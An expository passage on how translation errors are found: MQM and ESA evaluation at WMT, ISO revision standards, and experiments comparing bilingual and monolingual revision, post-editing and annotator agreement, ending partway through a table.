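Professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. Human P, which WMT's raters had put last, was a deliberately free paraphrase of other human translations. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favour literal translations because these are easier to rate.

The middle columns of the table suggest that the change in ranking came from the evaluators, although people often cite these results as an argument for MQM. Switching from crowd workers to professionals on the same 0–6 scale was enough to move all the human translations to the top. Adding MQM did not change the order of the translations in the table.

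MQM showed a much clearer gap between the best human and best machine translations into German than the 0–6 scale did. The human translation averaged 0.75 penalty points per segment, and the machine translation 2.02. Scores from the two professional methods correlated only moderately on individual segments, at about 0.5.

Meaning (accuracy) errors were more often major than fluency errors. In the German translations, 24 percent of accuracy errors were major, compared with 2 percent of fluency errors. In the English translations, the figures were 69 percent and 11 percent. Ranking the systems by accuracy errors alone gave almost the same order as ranking them by all errors.

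The error types also helped distinguish human mistakes from machine ones. Machines lost far more points for mistranslations, but human translators lost more for additions and, in English, for omissions. Freitag and colleagues suggest that people sometimes give up some accuracy to make a text read better. A reviewer could use this pattern to decide what to look for, although the systems in this study are now more than six years old.

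### What recent evaluation campaigns use

WMT has since moved most of its human evaluation to Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler method. Annotators highlight each error and mark it as minor or major, but do not choose a type. They then score the whole segment from 0 to 100 with their highlights still visible. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for two.

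Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that newer ones have since overtaken, was the best system in that campaign. It came first or tied for first among the machines in 14 of the 16 language pairs, and equalled or beat the human translation in ten. Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that had one, compared with seven of 11 in 2024 (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The difference is weak evidence of a trend because the two years used different language pairs and the 2025 organizers chose harder texts.

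Language models had clearly improved since 2020, but beating the human translation at WMT does not show that they would beat a carefully revised one. WMT's professional translators do not necessarily edit their work as thoroughly as they would a sworn translation or a published book. The annotators' tastes may also have affected the results. Human translations were in the top group for both language pairs evaluated with MQM, but for only four of the 13 evaluated with ESA. Two pairs are too few to show that the method caused this difference, especially since the languages and annotators also differed.

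The top-ranked translation could also be poor. From English into Maasai, Gemini ranked first with 9.8 points out of 100, and the human translation scored 9.6. Annotators agreed less on that pair than on any other ESA pair with a published agreement figure, so the low scores may partly reflect unreliable ratings.

Human annotators caught problems that automatic scores had missed. For Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking of systems, but human annotators gave it 3.2 out of 100, compared with 78.5 for the human translation. Systems for this language pair tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. Kocmi and colleagues explain that quality estimation would probably miss this because it typically ignores which language the translation should be in.

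WMT (2026) announced another change for that year's campaign. Annotators would see several translations of the same text side by side. The plan seems to have gone ahead, since the findings paper listed in the conference programme at Machine Translate's *WMT26* is titled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". WMT also said that many language pairs would have no human reference translation. The references that exist are machine translations that people have post-edited or that software has selected and reviewed, according to WMT's description of its automatic scoring task. This makes the 2026 campaign less useful for comparing machines with independent human translators.

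Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested the side-by-side method in *Contrastive ESA*, with professional translators rating English-to-Japanese translations. Showing three translations at once cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and different annotators gave the same translation more similar scores.

### Does a typology help people find errors?

A list of error types might work as a checklist, with "omission" reminding evaluators to look for missing content. Requiring evaluators to highlight exact words also prevents them from rejecting a sentence on a vague impression. Freitag and colleagues think this requirement protects free but correct translations from unfair penalties, which would mean fewer false alarms. But classifying errors also takes attention away from finding them. MQM's guidelines for researchers recommend removing irrelevant types to reduce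 ambiguity and mental effort. A limit of five errors per segment also gives evaluators a reason to stop looking.

A direct test would give translations with known errors to two groups of equally skilled reviewers, with the same amount of time for each group. One group would classify errors with a typology, and the other would only mark them. Researchers could compare the groups' detection and false alarm rates. None of the studies above did this. Freitag and colleagues had no independent list of the real errors, so their results cannot show whether the professionals who used MQM found more of those errors.

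In a small trial by Zouhar and colleagues, annotators marked an average of 2.8 errors per segment with standard ESA and 3.5 with clearer guidelines, a detailed tutorial and a better rating scale. Neither version asked for error types, so better instructions can lead people to mark more errors without a typology. In the main trial, annotators marked 1.9 errors per segment when they saw one translation and between 1.3 and 1.6 when they saw several. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that finding a mistake in one translation helps people find it in another, but these counts do not support that. Neither trial had a set of known errors to check against, so the extra marks could be real errors or false alarms.

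Marking more errors does not always make an annotation better. After the 2025 campaign, a machine-translation researcher with experience as a translator re-examined the English–Serbian annotations and found that annotators had missed some words that do not exist in Serbian and marked some entirely correct passages as errors. Some annotators had marked every word of a translation as wrong because it used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, then given it anything from 10 to 90 points. The researcher re-annotated 40 documents and found notably more errors in the output of two systems that had ranked highly. This was one person's judgment, and the original annotators had used ESA, which does not classify errors by type, but it is hard to attribute a missed non-existent word to a difference of opinion.

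Having people review existing error marks may improve annotation more than adding categories to the typology. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) describes a study in which people corrected MQM marks made by software instead of starting from scratch. They found errors that would otherwise have gone unmarked and took up to 12 percent less time. Both methods used MQM, so the typology cannot explain the improvement.

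MQM's guidelines suggest testing evaluators on texts with known errors. An organization that does this could have half of its evaluators work without the list of error types, to see whether the list helps evaluators catch more errors.

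## Bilingual revision: comparing the output with its source

In the translation industry, finding meaning errors is mostly the job of a second translator, who compares the translation with its source. ISO 17100, a standard for translation companies (ISO, 2015), calls this comparison "revision" and distinguishes it from two similar steps.

| Step | Who does it | What they examine | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
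| Check | The translator | Their own translation | Yes |
| Revision | A second person, with a translator's qualifications | The translation against the source | Yes |
| Review | A specialist in the subject | The translation only | If the client wants it |

The standard requires the reviser to be "a person other than the translator", as quoted by Ciobanu, Ragni and Secară (2019) in *Speech Synthesis in the Translation Revision Process*. One reason is that someone who has misread *höchstens* ("at most") as "at least" may well misread it again when checking. Some international organizations let their more experienced translators revise their own work. Ciobanu and colleagues consider that risky, because even experienced linguists miss errors.

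Under ISO 17100, a reviser must meet all the requirements for a translator, including a good understanding of the source language and one of three qualifications: a degree in translation, a degree in another field plus two years of full-time translating, or five years of full-time translating. Revisers also need experience translating or revising texts on the subject. Reviewers, as ISO defines them, need a qualification or experience in the subject, but the standard does not require them to know the source language.

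Few people use these words as strictly as the standard does. ISO (2019) acknowledges in its vocabulary for the field that practitioners use "revision", "editing", "proofreading" and "review" interchangeably, so a client who pays for any of them should ask whether someone will read the source.

EN 15038, the 2006 European standard that preceded ISO 17100, already required revision by a second person but was vague about whether that person had to compare the translation with the source. Robert (2014) points out in *La relecture unilingue* that one passage made this comparison part of revision, while another made it depend on the needs of the project. A company could therefore check the translation without the source and still claim to have followed the standard. Robert set out to measure what would be lost by skipping the comparison.

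### Revising a passage sentence by sentence

Suppose a reviser receives this translation of the German medicine leaflet:

"Take no more than two tablets a day, and not on an empty stomach. Swallow the tablets with a large glass of water. Do not drink alcohol during treatment. Keep the medicine for children inaccessible. If you miss a dose, take a double dose next time."

The reviser could deal with the last sentence like this:

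1. Read the English and work out what a patient would do. This patient would take a double dose.
2. Read the German: *Wenn Sie eine Einnahme vergessen haben, nehmen Sie beim nächsten Mal nicht die doppelte Menge.*
3. Go through the German piece by piece and look for each piece in the English. The missed dose, the next time and the double amount are all there, but *nicht* ("not") has no counterpart.
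4. Go through the English in the same way, in case the translator added something.
5. Make the smallest change that fixes the problem: "do not take a double dose next time".
6. Reread the corrected sentence with the ones around it, because a correction can introduce a new error.

A pharmacist might have questioned the double dose without seeing the German, but nobody would question "Swallow the tablets with a large glass of water", which is good English and sensible advice. The translator left out *unzerkaut*, which tells the patient not to chew the tablets, and a reviser would discover this only at step 3.

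The German sentence *Bewahren Sie das Arzneimittel für Kinder unzugänglich auf* tells people to keep the medicine where children cannot get at it. An almost word-for-word translation is "Keep the medicine for children inaccessible." A reviser who has just read the German knows what is meant and may accept the English, while one who starts with the English is more likely to read it as a patient would, as an instruction about children's medicine.

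Brian Mossop, who wrote a well-known textbook on revision, advises revisers to read each sentence of the translation before the matching source sentence. Ipsen and Dam (2016), in *Translation Revision*, quote his two reasons: the wording of the source can make it harder to judge the translation as writing in its own language, and reading the translation first is a "golden opportunity" to see it as its users will.

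Mossop gives the same advice for whole texts. In his ideal procedure, as Robert describes it, the reviser first reads the entire translation for logic and style, then compares it with the source for accuracy and completeness. The reviser reads the translation once more for grammar, punctuation, layout, consistent terminology and any mistakes introduced during revision, and checks the numbers separately. Mossop admits that this takes a long time, and recommends it for texts that will stay in use or that people will rely on for important decisions.

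A Canadian manual by Paul Horguelin and Louise Brunette instead tells revisers to read the whole source first, then compare the two texts, make corrections, and finally read the revised translation. Both recommendations came from experience and reasoning. Mossop said he relied on logic because there was no research to go by.

Working translators often do less than either procedure requires. Ciobanu and colleagues cite a survey of 55 professionals in which 52 percent compared the translation with the source line by line. They also cite a study of Danish translation companies, where the preferred method was to read the translation and check the source only where that seemed necessary, which a company should not call revision under ISO 17100.

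### How much the comparison adds

Robert tested four procedures with 16 professional revisers in 2009. They revised master's students' French translations of four Dutch press releases, each about 500 words long. A panel of nine specialists had agreed on which passages were wrong, which gave Robert a list of known errors that the studies of error typologies lacked. Each reviser used a different procedure for each text. Most worked at their usual workplace, at market rates and with no time limit. The revisers thought aloud while software recorded their typing.

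In the monolingual procedure, revisers read the French and looked at the Dutch only if they had doubts. In the bilingual procedure, they compared the two texts. The other two procedures combined both readings, one starting with the monolingual reading and the other with the bilingual. Robert counted an error as corrected if the reviser fixed it properly, and as detected if there was any sign that the reviser had noticed it, such as a failed correction or a remark.

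| Procedure | Accuracy errors corrected | Accuracy errors detected | Other errors corrected | Other errors detected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | 18% | 31% | 37% | 46% | 20 min 33 s |
| Bilingual | 46% | 59% | 41% | 47% | 26 min 43 s |
| Bilingual, then monolingual | 54% | 66% | 44% | 52% | 34 min 3 s |
| Monolingual, then bilingual | 42% | 55% | 48% | 61% | 31 min 30 s |

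The "other errors" were mistakes in the French and wording that did not suit the readers or the purpose of the text.

On average, revisers left about eight of every ten accuracy errors in place after a monolingual reading and between five and six after a bilingual one. All three procedures that included a comparison were significantly better than the monolingual one at both detecting and correcting accuracy errors. The monolingual revisers had the Dutch text at hand and could check anything that seemed doubtful, but most accuracy errors evidently raised no suspicion.

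Comparing the texts also seems to have helped revisers correct the accuracy errors they detected. They properly corrected about 78 percent of these errors with the bilingual procedure, compared with about 58 percent with the monolingual one.

For the other errors, Robert found no significant differences between the monolingual procedure and the rest. She had expected revisers to do better on these when they could concentrate on the French without being influenced by the Dutch. But revisers using the bilingual procedure corrected slightly more of them, 41 percent against 37 percent with the monolingual one. With only 16 revisers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

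Revisers corrected 26 percent of all errors with the monolingual procedure and 43 percent with the bilingual one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Robert's abstract accordingly describes monolingual revision as not significantly less effective than bilingual revision. The pooled figure combines a large difference in accuracy errors with a small one in all other errors, so it does not show that checking the source makes little difference. Robert recommends the bilingual procedure for full revision.

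The comparison added six minutes, or 30 percent, to the average time, but this difference was not significant either. Mossop had expected comparison to take much longer because the reviser has twice as much to read. Revision with a second reading of the translation did take significantly longer than a single monolingual reading, but it is doubtful that the second reading also improves quality. According to Ipsen and Dam, Robert and her colleague Luuk Van Waes found no significant differences in quality among the three procedures that included a comparison. The gap between 54 and 42 percent in the table is therefore poor evidence for doing the bilingual reading first.

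The main strength of Robert's experiment is that every reviser used every procedure, so better revisers cannot explain the bilingual procedure's advantage. Its main weakness is its small size. The statistical tests also did not separate the effect of the procedure from the effects of particular texts and revisers, which Robert says needs further analysis. Thinking aloud may have changed how the revisers read. But a rise from 18 to 46 percent is large, and earlier research supports the same conclusion.

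Louise Brunette, Chantal Gagnon and Jonathan Hine wanted to develop a faster method of revision, according to Robert, and expected that an experienced reviser who knew the subject could do without the source. The experiment they published in 2005 had the opposite result. Mossop (2007) summarizes it in *Empirical studies of revision*. Fourteen professional translators revised 23 translations totaling about 19,000 words, some from French into English and the rest from English into French. They first compared the translations with their sources, and a few days later revised the same translations without the sources. A group of university teachers and professional revisers judged the changes.

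The translators who worked into French missed 727 needed corrections when they compared the translations with their sources and 890 when they did not. Working without the source, they corrected only 81 errors and introduced 89, so the texts ended up slightly worse than before revision. They introduced more errors when comparing, 113, but also corrected far more, 244 if the judges were looking for the same 971 errors in both rounds. Comparison also produced more readable texts, which would be surprising if the source were only a distraction.

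The order of the two rounds complicates these results. The translators had already seen the sources when they revised monolingually, which should have helped them, but they may have been less careful with texts they had just revised. Brunette and her colleagues also suggest that the translators were not used to working without the source, so the finding that monolingual revision did more harm than good may not apply to people who are used to it. Robert's experiment is better evidence on the size of the difference because her revisers saw each text only once.

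Hans Krings studied which errors remain when revisers can't see the source. Mossop also summarizes this work, published in English as *Repairing Texts* in 2001. In one part of the study, which involved 52 German-speaking students of technical translation, students corrected machine translations from English without seeing the English. On average, they fixed almost 80 percent of the errors, and the mean rating that teachers and professional translators gave the sentences rose from 2.39 to 3.38 out of 5.

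The errors that survived were typically ones that would seriously mislead a reader. Krings's students fixed only about half of the cases in which the system had mistaken one part of speech for another. The heading "Clean filters", for example, could be an instruction to clean the filters or a label for filters that are clean. If the system picks the wrong meaning, the German heading still looks correct to a reader. The students tried to guess the original meaning from context and general knowledge, and often wrote sentences that meant something completely different.

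Krings first published the study in 1994, and much of the 80 percent probably consisted of gross errors that newer systems rarely make. A reviser working without the source today would probably fix a smaller share.

### Which text to read first

A reviser who has both texts still misses many errors. Ipsen and Dam asked nine people to revise a Danish translation of a Spanish advertisement for a mobile phone company. The translation had 514 words and 45 errors, some original and some added by the researchers. The revisers had 40 minutes and could choose their own procedure. Ipsen and Dam recorded their screens and interviewed them afterwards about what they had noticed and how they had worked.

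The nine revisers detected 51 percent of the errors. The table gives results for some error types, counting each error once per reviser.

| Type of error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Grammar | 23 of 27 (85%) |
| Terminology and phrasing typical of the field | 25 of 36 (69%) |
| Idiom | 28 of 45 (62%) |
| Accuracy | 27 of 54 (50%) |
| Completeness | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Spelling | 22 of 54 (41%) |
| Punctuation | 16 of 45 (36%) |
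| Facts | 6 of 18 (33%) |

The revisers found 53 percent of the language errors and 50 percent of the errors of accuracy and completeness. They did better on grammar than on accuracy, which fits the idea that bad language is easier to notice than a wrong meaning, but the text had only three grammar errors. They also overlooked more spelling and punctuation errors than accuracy errors, though Ipsen and Dam had prevented the spelling checker from marking the misspelled words. The 50 percent is the more worrying figure, since every reviser had the Spanish text next to the Danish one. It is close to the 59 percent that Robert's professionals detected with the bilingual procedure.

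Individual revisers found between 38 and 80 percent of the errors. In Ipsen and Dam's ranking, the top five revisers all read the translation first, while the other four started with the source. Some applied their order to the whole text and others to each sentence or segment. The averages below come from Ipsen and Dam's individual results.

| Read first | Revisers | All errors detected | Accuracy and completeness errors detected |
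|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 5 | 59% | 65% |
| Source | 4 | 41% | 31% |

In this group, people who started with the source were much worse at finding meaning errors, though reading the source first might be expected to help with meaning, if not with style. A possible explanation is that someone who already knows what a sentence should mean reads that meaning into the translation, as with "the medicine for children".

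This result calls for caution. One reviser found 80 percent of the errors, far more than anyone else. Without that person, the average for those who started with the translation falls from 59 to 53 percent. The groups also nearly overlap, since the weakest reviser who started with the translation found 22 errors and the strongest who started with the source found 21. The figures for meaning errors are based on only eight errors in the text. If reading order made no difference, the chance of such a perfect split would be 1 in 126, but Ipsen and Dam had not set out to test the effect of reading order. They noticed this pattern in the results and might have noticed others instead.

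The revisers also chose their own procedures, so better revisers may have preferred to start with the translation. Six were in the final semester of a master's programme in translation and three had recently graduated from it. Only three had any revision experience. Ipsen and Dam relied mainly on the revisers' own accounts of their reading order, because a screen recording does not show where someone is looking.

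The groups differed in more than reading order. Ipsen and Dam's three best revisers never compared the texts throughout. They read the translation, looked at the source when in doubt, and then read the translation again on its own. Robert's professionals did badly with much the same method, yet these three found 18 of a possible 24 errors of accuracy and completeness. The layout may have helped, because they worked in a translation program that put each Spanish segment beside its Danish translation, whereas Robert's revisers had the source on paper and the translation on a screen. The Danish group could easily glance at the source and may have done so more often than they realized.

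Where the studies disagree on whether to compare the output with its source, Robert's deserves more weight because she assigned the revision procedures, which Ipsen and Dam did not do. Three revisers' success with a method they liked does not justify dropping a full comparison.

There is little other evidence on reading order. Robert describes a 2009 study by Alexander Künzli in which revisers who began with the source did significantly worse on one of three texts, with no significant difference on the other two. Robert's own revisers corrected 42 percent of accuracy errors when they read the whole translation before comparing it with the source, and 46 percent when they went straight to the comparison. Reading the whole translation first therefore had no obvious benefit for accuracy. But her experiment did not control which text people read first within each sentence, so it does not test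 Mossop's advice about sentences. To test it, researchers would have to assign that order at random and use an eye tracker to check that revisers kept to it.

The advice to read each translated sentence before its source currently rests on a plausible argument and some weak evidence. Reading in this order takes no extra time, so a reviser loses little by doing it. The argument for comparing every sentence with the source is much stronger.

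Revisers can also listen to the source while they look at the translation. Ciobanu and colleagues had 11 professional and trainee translators revise a French financial report's English translation, which contained 33 errors. Five could have a synthetic voice read the French aloud, and did so for almost every segment. They did better than the six who worked in silence, especially with accuracy errors, but with such small groups, one or two good revisers could account for the difference. Eye tracking showed that both groups looked more at the English than at the French.

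### Rules for checking machine translation

ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017), published two years after ISO 17100, covers post-edited machine translation, which the earlier standard does not. It describes two levels of post-editing: full, which should produce a text comparable to a human translation, and light, which should produce one that is merely comprehensible. The standard lists checking accuracy among the purposes of post-editing, which, unlike translation, involves three texts: the source, the machine's output and the final version. The post-editor therefore has to work with the source, as a reviser does.

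A comprehensible text can still be wrong, but according to *Machine Translation Post-Editing Levels* (Nunziatini and Marg, 2020), the standard expects light post-editors to concentrate on accuracy and disregard style. Nunziatini and Marg, who work for the large translation company Welocalize, report that clients often misunderstand the two levels. The terms "light" and "full" describe the quality of the final text, but some clients think that a good machine translation needs light post-editing and a bad one needs full post-editing.

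Unlike ISO 17100, ISO 18587 does not require a second person to work on the text. Nunziatini and Marg explain that it only requires some process for making sure that the result meets the client's specifications. Many clients who want a second person therefore require one in their contracts.

Whether one post-editor is enough depends partly on whether post-editing counts as revision or translation. Because a machine wrote the draft, the post-editor could count as the reviser who compares it with the source. But post-editors also write new sentences and make decisions, and if they work alone, no second person compares those with the source. They may also accept a fluent sentence that a translator working from scratch would never have written. Balbo's *Planned Revision of ISO 17100* reports that experts are debating whether to treat post-editing as revision or as a first translation that still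 needs revising. Some want to merge the two standards, because many translators now routinely use machine translation.

Both standards are under revision. ISO confirmed the 2015 edition of ISO 17100 in 2020 and still lists it as current, while a working group prepares a second edition. The new version of ISO 18587 is further along. The German standards institute, DIN (2026), opened a draft for public comment from 11 September to 11 November 2026. Its title refers to "non-human translation output" instead of machine translation. Crossley explains in *ISO 18587* that the experts wanted wording that would also cover generative AI and large language models. The new version also places more emphasis on assessing risk and adds a clause to help project managers decide whether a text is suitable for post-editing, according to Crossley, who had expected publication in October 2026.

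Companies follow these standards by choice or because a client insists. In US health care, a check of important machine translations is a legal duty. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes, and HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) is the rule that the Department of Health and Human Services issued to put it into practice. The current wording is in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. If a health provider covered by the rule uses machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result in any of these cases:

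- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A consent form or a medicine leaflet would normally meet all three conditions. The requirement was still in the regulations on 20 July 2026. Some states have their own rules about disclosing and reviewing AI translations, and Mondaq's *AI in healthcare translation and interpretive services* warns providers that these vary by state.

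The federal rule leaves two practical questions open. One is when the translator has to review the machine translation. According to McDermott's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, a law firm's summary of official guidance, the translator should review critical documents "as soon as practicable". That seems to allow a hospital to give a patient a machine translation before anyone has checked it.

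ISO defines a "review" as a reading of the translation alone. The US rule requires a qualified translator, who should be able to compare the two texts, but its clause on machine translation does not explicitly require a comparison. A hospital could send a translator only the Vietnamese version of a consent form and ask whether it reads well. To get a bilingual revision, the hospital has to send the English form too and ask the translator to compare the two sentence by sentence.

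## What experienced reviewers miss and how far they agree

A translator who compares a consent form with its source sentence by sentence can still approve a form that contains errors. Suppose a medicine leaflet says "at least two tablets a day" where the German has *höchstens* ("at most"). The check can fail in four ways:

- The reviser does not notice the error.
- The reviser notices it but leaves it, perhaps through doubt about the German or lack of time.
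- The reviser corrects it wrongly, for example to "two tablets a day", which turns a maximum into a fixed dose.
- The reviser corrects it but introduces a new error, such as dropping the words "swallow the tablets whole" while tidying the next sentence.

The finished text doesn't show whether a reviser overlooked an uncorrected error or decided to leave it. Researchers can sometimes tell if revisers think aloud as they work. The professional revisers in Robert's study did this, and even with the bilingual procedure they failed to correct more than a fifth of the accuracy errors they noticed.

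### Ten professionals revising the same drafts

Alexander Künzli had ten professional translators think aloud while they revised three texts translated from French into German. A specialist in each subject then assessed the results. Künzli (2006), *Translation revision*, covers an instruction manual, and Künzli (2007), which has the same main title, covers a legal text.

Nobody could overlook the main problem in the manual, because the draft gave four alternative translations of one technical term. According to Mossop, only one of the ten revisers solved it, by looking at the rest of the sentence and realizing that the term was a synonym for another one used earlier in it. The other nine searched term banks and Google but did not think of using the text itself. A single term is weak evidence of how often revisers fail, and none of the ten specialized in technical translation. But the nine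 did not fail because of inattention, so telling them to be more careful would not have helped.

On the legal text, only three of the ten revisers had more justified changes than unnecessary changes, new errors and missed corrections combined. Four made the draft worse.

Revisers who worked slowly did not always do better. The two who took longest produced the two best versions, which the evaluator considered acceptable, but the next two slowest produced two of the worst, both inferior to the draft. The order of the work may have mattered more. Revisers who started with the legal text improved it, while those who left it until last made it worse, and some of them said they were fed up. The reviser who did worst on the legal text had done it last and ranked best on one of the other texts.

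With ten revisers and three texts, only a few people can have done the legal text last, so this is weak evidence about tiredness. But scheduling the riskiest text first takes no extra work.

In Künzli's recordings, some revisers also said that they should not make unnecessary changes while they were making them. One reviser went back over every change and asked whether it was needed. That reviser was the slowest of the ten and produced the second-best version.

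### Scoring revisers on their daily work

Peter Arthern, who headed the English translation service of what is now the Council of the European Union, wanted to measure how well his revisers did their ordinary work. Mossop describes the method, which Arthern published in 1983. For each of twelve revisers, Arthern went through a month's output until he had found 200 places where the reviser had changed something or should have done. He sorted them into four groups:

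- *X*: a substantive error that the reviser left or introduced
- *F*: a formal error that the reviser left, meaning one that does not distort the overall meaning
- *U*: an unnecessary change
- *C*: a necessary correction or an improvement in readability

*Score* = *X* + *F* ÷ 2 + *U* ÷ 3

Lower scores are better. The twelve revisers scored between 17 and 65 in one year and between 8 and 40 in a later year. The table shows the two extremes.

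| | *X* | *F* | *U* | *C* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 16 | 92 | 9 | 83 | 16 + 46 + 3 = 65 |
| Best | 1 | 2 | 18 | 179 | 1 + 1 + 6 = 8 |

The two were colleagues in the same service, but one left or introduced 16 times as many substantive errors as the other. The formula is a poor guide to meaning errors because it counts a substantive error as only two formal ones. A reviser who left 16 substantive errors and did everything else perfectly would have scored 16, better than all twelve revisers in the first year. Arthern later tried the simpler formula *X* + *F*, which ignores unnecessary changes and weights both kinds of error equally. It ranked 14 revisers in almost the same order as the first formula had, although one who made many unnecessary changes rose from 13th to 10th. Both formulas also count only the errors Arthern noticed.

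In *The impact of specialised translator training and professional experience on legal translation*, Prieto Ramos and Guzmán (2024) used a fixed list of errors. They gave 44 translators who work for international organizations the same 494-word Spanish translation of an English report on court procedures to revise. Four other translators had helped them identify 12 errors in it that a reviser had to correct.

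The 44 translators missed an average of 4.45 of the 12 errors, with individual totals ranging from one to eight. Thirty of them introduced no new errors, and nobody introduced more than two. But almost half of their changes were unnecessary, although they had been told to correct errors and not to polish the style.

Training in the subject made more difference than experience. Translators with a specialization in legal translation and at least three years' practice missed 3.5 errors on average, while equally experienced translators with degrees in neither translation nor law missed 6. Only one of the seven translators without either degree caught the most serious mistakes, such as translating "magistrate" as *magistrado*, a more senior kind of judge.

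The translators also gave their opinion of the draft. The one who did worst, missing eight of the 12 errors, said it "seems to be the work of a specialised translator". The one who did best complained that it ignored the conventions of legal writing. Harsher opinions did not always go with better results, since the harshest group had only middling results. Even so, if a client asks revisers whether a translation was good, the one who missed the most errors may give the most reassuring answer.

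### Post-editing fluent machine translation

If fluent errors are harder to see, people should correct a smaller share of them in the output of newer systems. Yamada (2019) tested this in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* by repeating an experiment from 2014. In both experiments, Japanese university students majoring in English post-edited a 486-word Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs. The 43 students in the first experiment worked on a draft from Google's statistical system, and the 28 in the second worked on one from its neural system.

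| | Statistical draft | Neural draft |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Corrected, on average | 24.1 (78%) | 6.8 (68%) |
| Left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The students corrected a smaller share of the neural system's errors, but their final text had fewer than half as many major errors. Yamada concludes that the difference between the two correction rates is not significant. The neural draft had only ten major errors, so one very hard error could lower the rate by several points.

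One sentence accounted for 38 percent of the errors that students left in the neural version. The English says that Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, "turned to NeXT Computer". The Japanese translation said he moved there, as if he had changed jobs, and most students accepted it. Another sentence says that Jobs "was credited in *Toy Story*" as an executive producer, which the system translated as "became a member". Some students drew on what they knew about Jobs and changed this to "invested money", which was also a meaning error. Jobs did invest in the company that made the film, but the sentence does not say so.

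These two sentences were also the hardest in the statistical version. Two others that had caused many errors in 2014 were no longer a problem, because the neural system translated them better. The newer system seems to have removed the easier errors and left the hard ones, which would lower the correction rate even if fluent writing hid no errors. The experiment therefore does not show how much, if at all, fluency lowered the rate.

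Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, separately counted the errors that people left unchanged, corrected wrongly or introduced. Three neural systems translated abstracts of papers on language technology from English into French. Sixteen researchers in the field, whom the team had encouraged to work on their own papers, post-edited the translations, as did a group of four translators and linguists. The table covers the abstracts that both groups edited and gives figures as percentages of the errors in the machine translations.

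| | Researchers | Translators and linguists |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors corrected | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Machine errors corrected wrongly | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| Machine errors left unchanged | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |
| New errors introduced | 33 | 26 |
| Errors in the final text | 131 | 190 |

Errors that people left unchanged were the largest group in both sets of final texts. But a quarter of the errors in the researchers' versions were new, so checking only for the machine's errors would miss them. The researchers' advantage probably came from knowing both the content of their own papers and the terms. A larger share of the errors in their versions concerned content, including omissions. The counts also include errors of terminology, grammar and style, and because the other group had only four people, they are weak evidence about translators in general.

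Both teams used drafts from dedicated translation systems, not large language models. The experiments are therefore more useful for showing how people fail than for predicting how many errors they would leave in a current model's output.

### Does it matter who people think wrote the draft?

Revisers often do not know whether a draft came from a person or a machine. In Prieto Ramos and Guzmán's study, two-thirds of the translators thought a machine could have produced the draft, although it was a person's work.

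*Does the perceived source of a translation* (Li and Daems, 2025) summarizes a 2020 study in which Joke Daems and Lieve Macken deceived professional translators to test how beliefs about a translation's source affect their editing. Some translators believed they were revising a human translation but had machine output, and some believed they were post-editing machine output but had a human translation. They changed and improved machine output most when they thought a person had written it. One possible reason is that translators learn to make only necessary changes when they post-edit, so they may intervene less when a text is labeled "machine translation".

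Li and Daems found a less consistent pattern among 16 master's students in China, who revised two short English translations, one of a news text and one of a literary essay. Each student had a human translation of one text and a machine translation of the other, and guessed which was which. Every draft had eight errors worth 14 points, two for each critical error and one for each minor error.

*Revision quality* = (points corrected − points introduced) ÷ points in the draft

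For the human translation of the news text, the four students who thought a person had translated it averaged 0.20, and the four who thought it was machine output averaged 0.04. For the machine translation of the essay, the averages were 0.29 and 0.30, so belief made almost no difference. The results for the machine translation of the news text seem to support Daems and Macken, with 0.29 for "human" and 0.20 for "machine", but the 0.29 comes from only one student.

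The students also formed these beliefs themselves, so those who guessed "human" may have been better or worse revisers than the others. Daems and Macken's result deserves more weight because they controlled what the translators believed. It suggests that giving reviewers of AI output the same instructions as revisers of human work would be an easy precaution. Neither study supports hiding where a draft came from, which would also deprive reviewers of clues about what to look for.

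### How far professional annotators agree

Counting missed errors requires a list of the real errors, but professionals working separately produce quite different lists. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) studied 18 professional translators who regularly mark errors with MQM. Eight marked news translated from Chinese into English, and ten marked news translated from English into German. Three people marked each segment.

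The researchers measured how far the marked words overlapped with a score called character F1:

*Character F1* = 2 × characters that both annotators marked ÷ (characters the first marked + characters the second marked)

A character that two annotators both marked counts half if they disagree about whether the error is major or minor, and complete agreement gives a score of 1. Agreement was 0.31 to 0.32 for Chinese–English and 0.32 to 0.35 for English–German. If two annotators each marked 100 characters and agreed on every severity, a score of 0.32 would mean they had 32 characters in common.

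This overstates the disagreement, because two people who see the same error may mark different stretches of text. One might mark "at least" and the other "at least two tablets a day". Riley and colleagues therefore also checked how often annotators' scores agreed on whether one translation was better than another, worse or equally good. The scores agreed on about 53 percent of comparisons for Chinese–English and 57 percent for English–German, compared with the 33 percent expected from picking one of the three answers at random.

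Earlier MQM annotators also had trouble agreeing. *MQM-APE* (2024) cites pairwise agreement of 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English from Freitag and colleagues, and notes that other rating methods did significantly worse. One annotator's marks are therefore a doubtful standard for judging another's.

### What a second pass adds

Riley and colleagues then had annotators review a finished set of marks without telling them who had made it. The annotators could delete, change or add marks. The table gives the results per 100 existing marks, with Chinese–English before the slash and English–German after it.

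| Who made the original marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | New marks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
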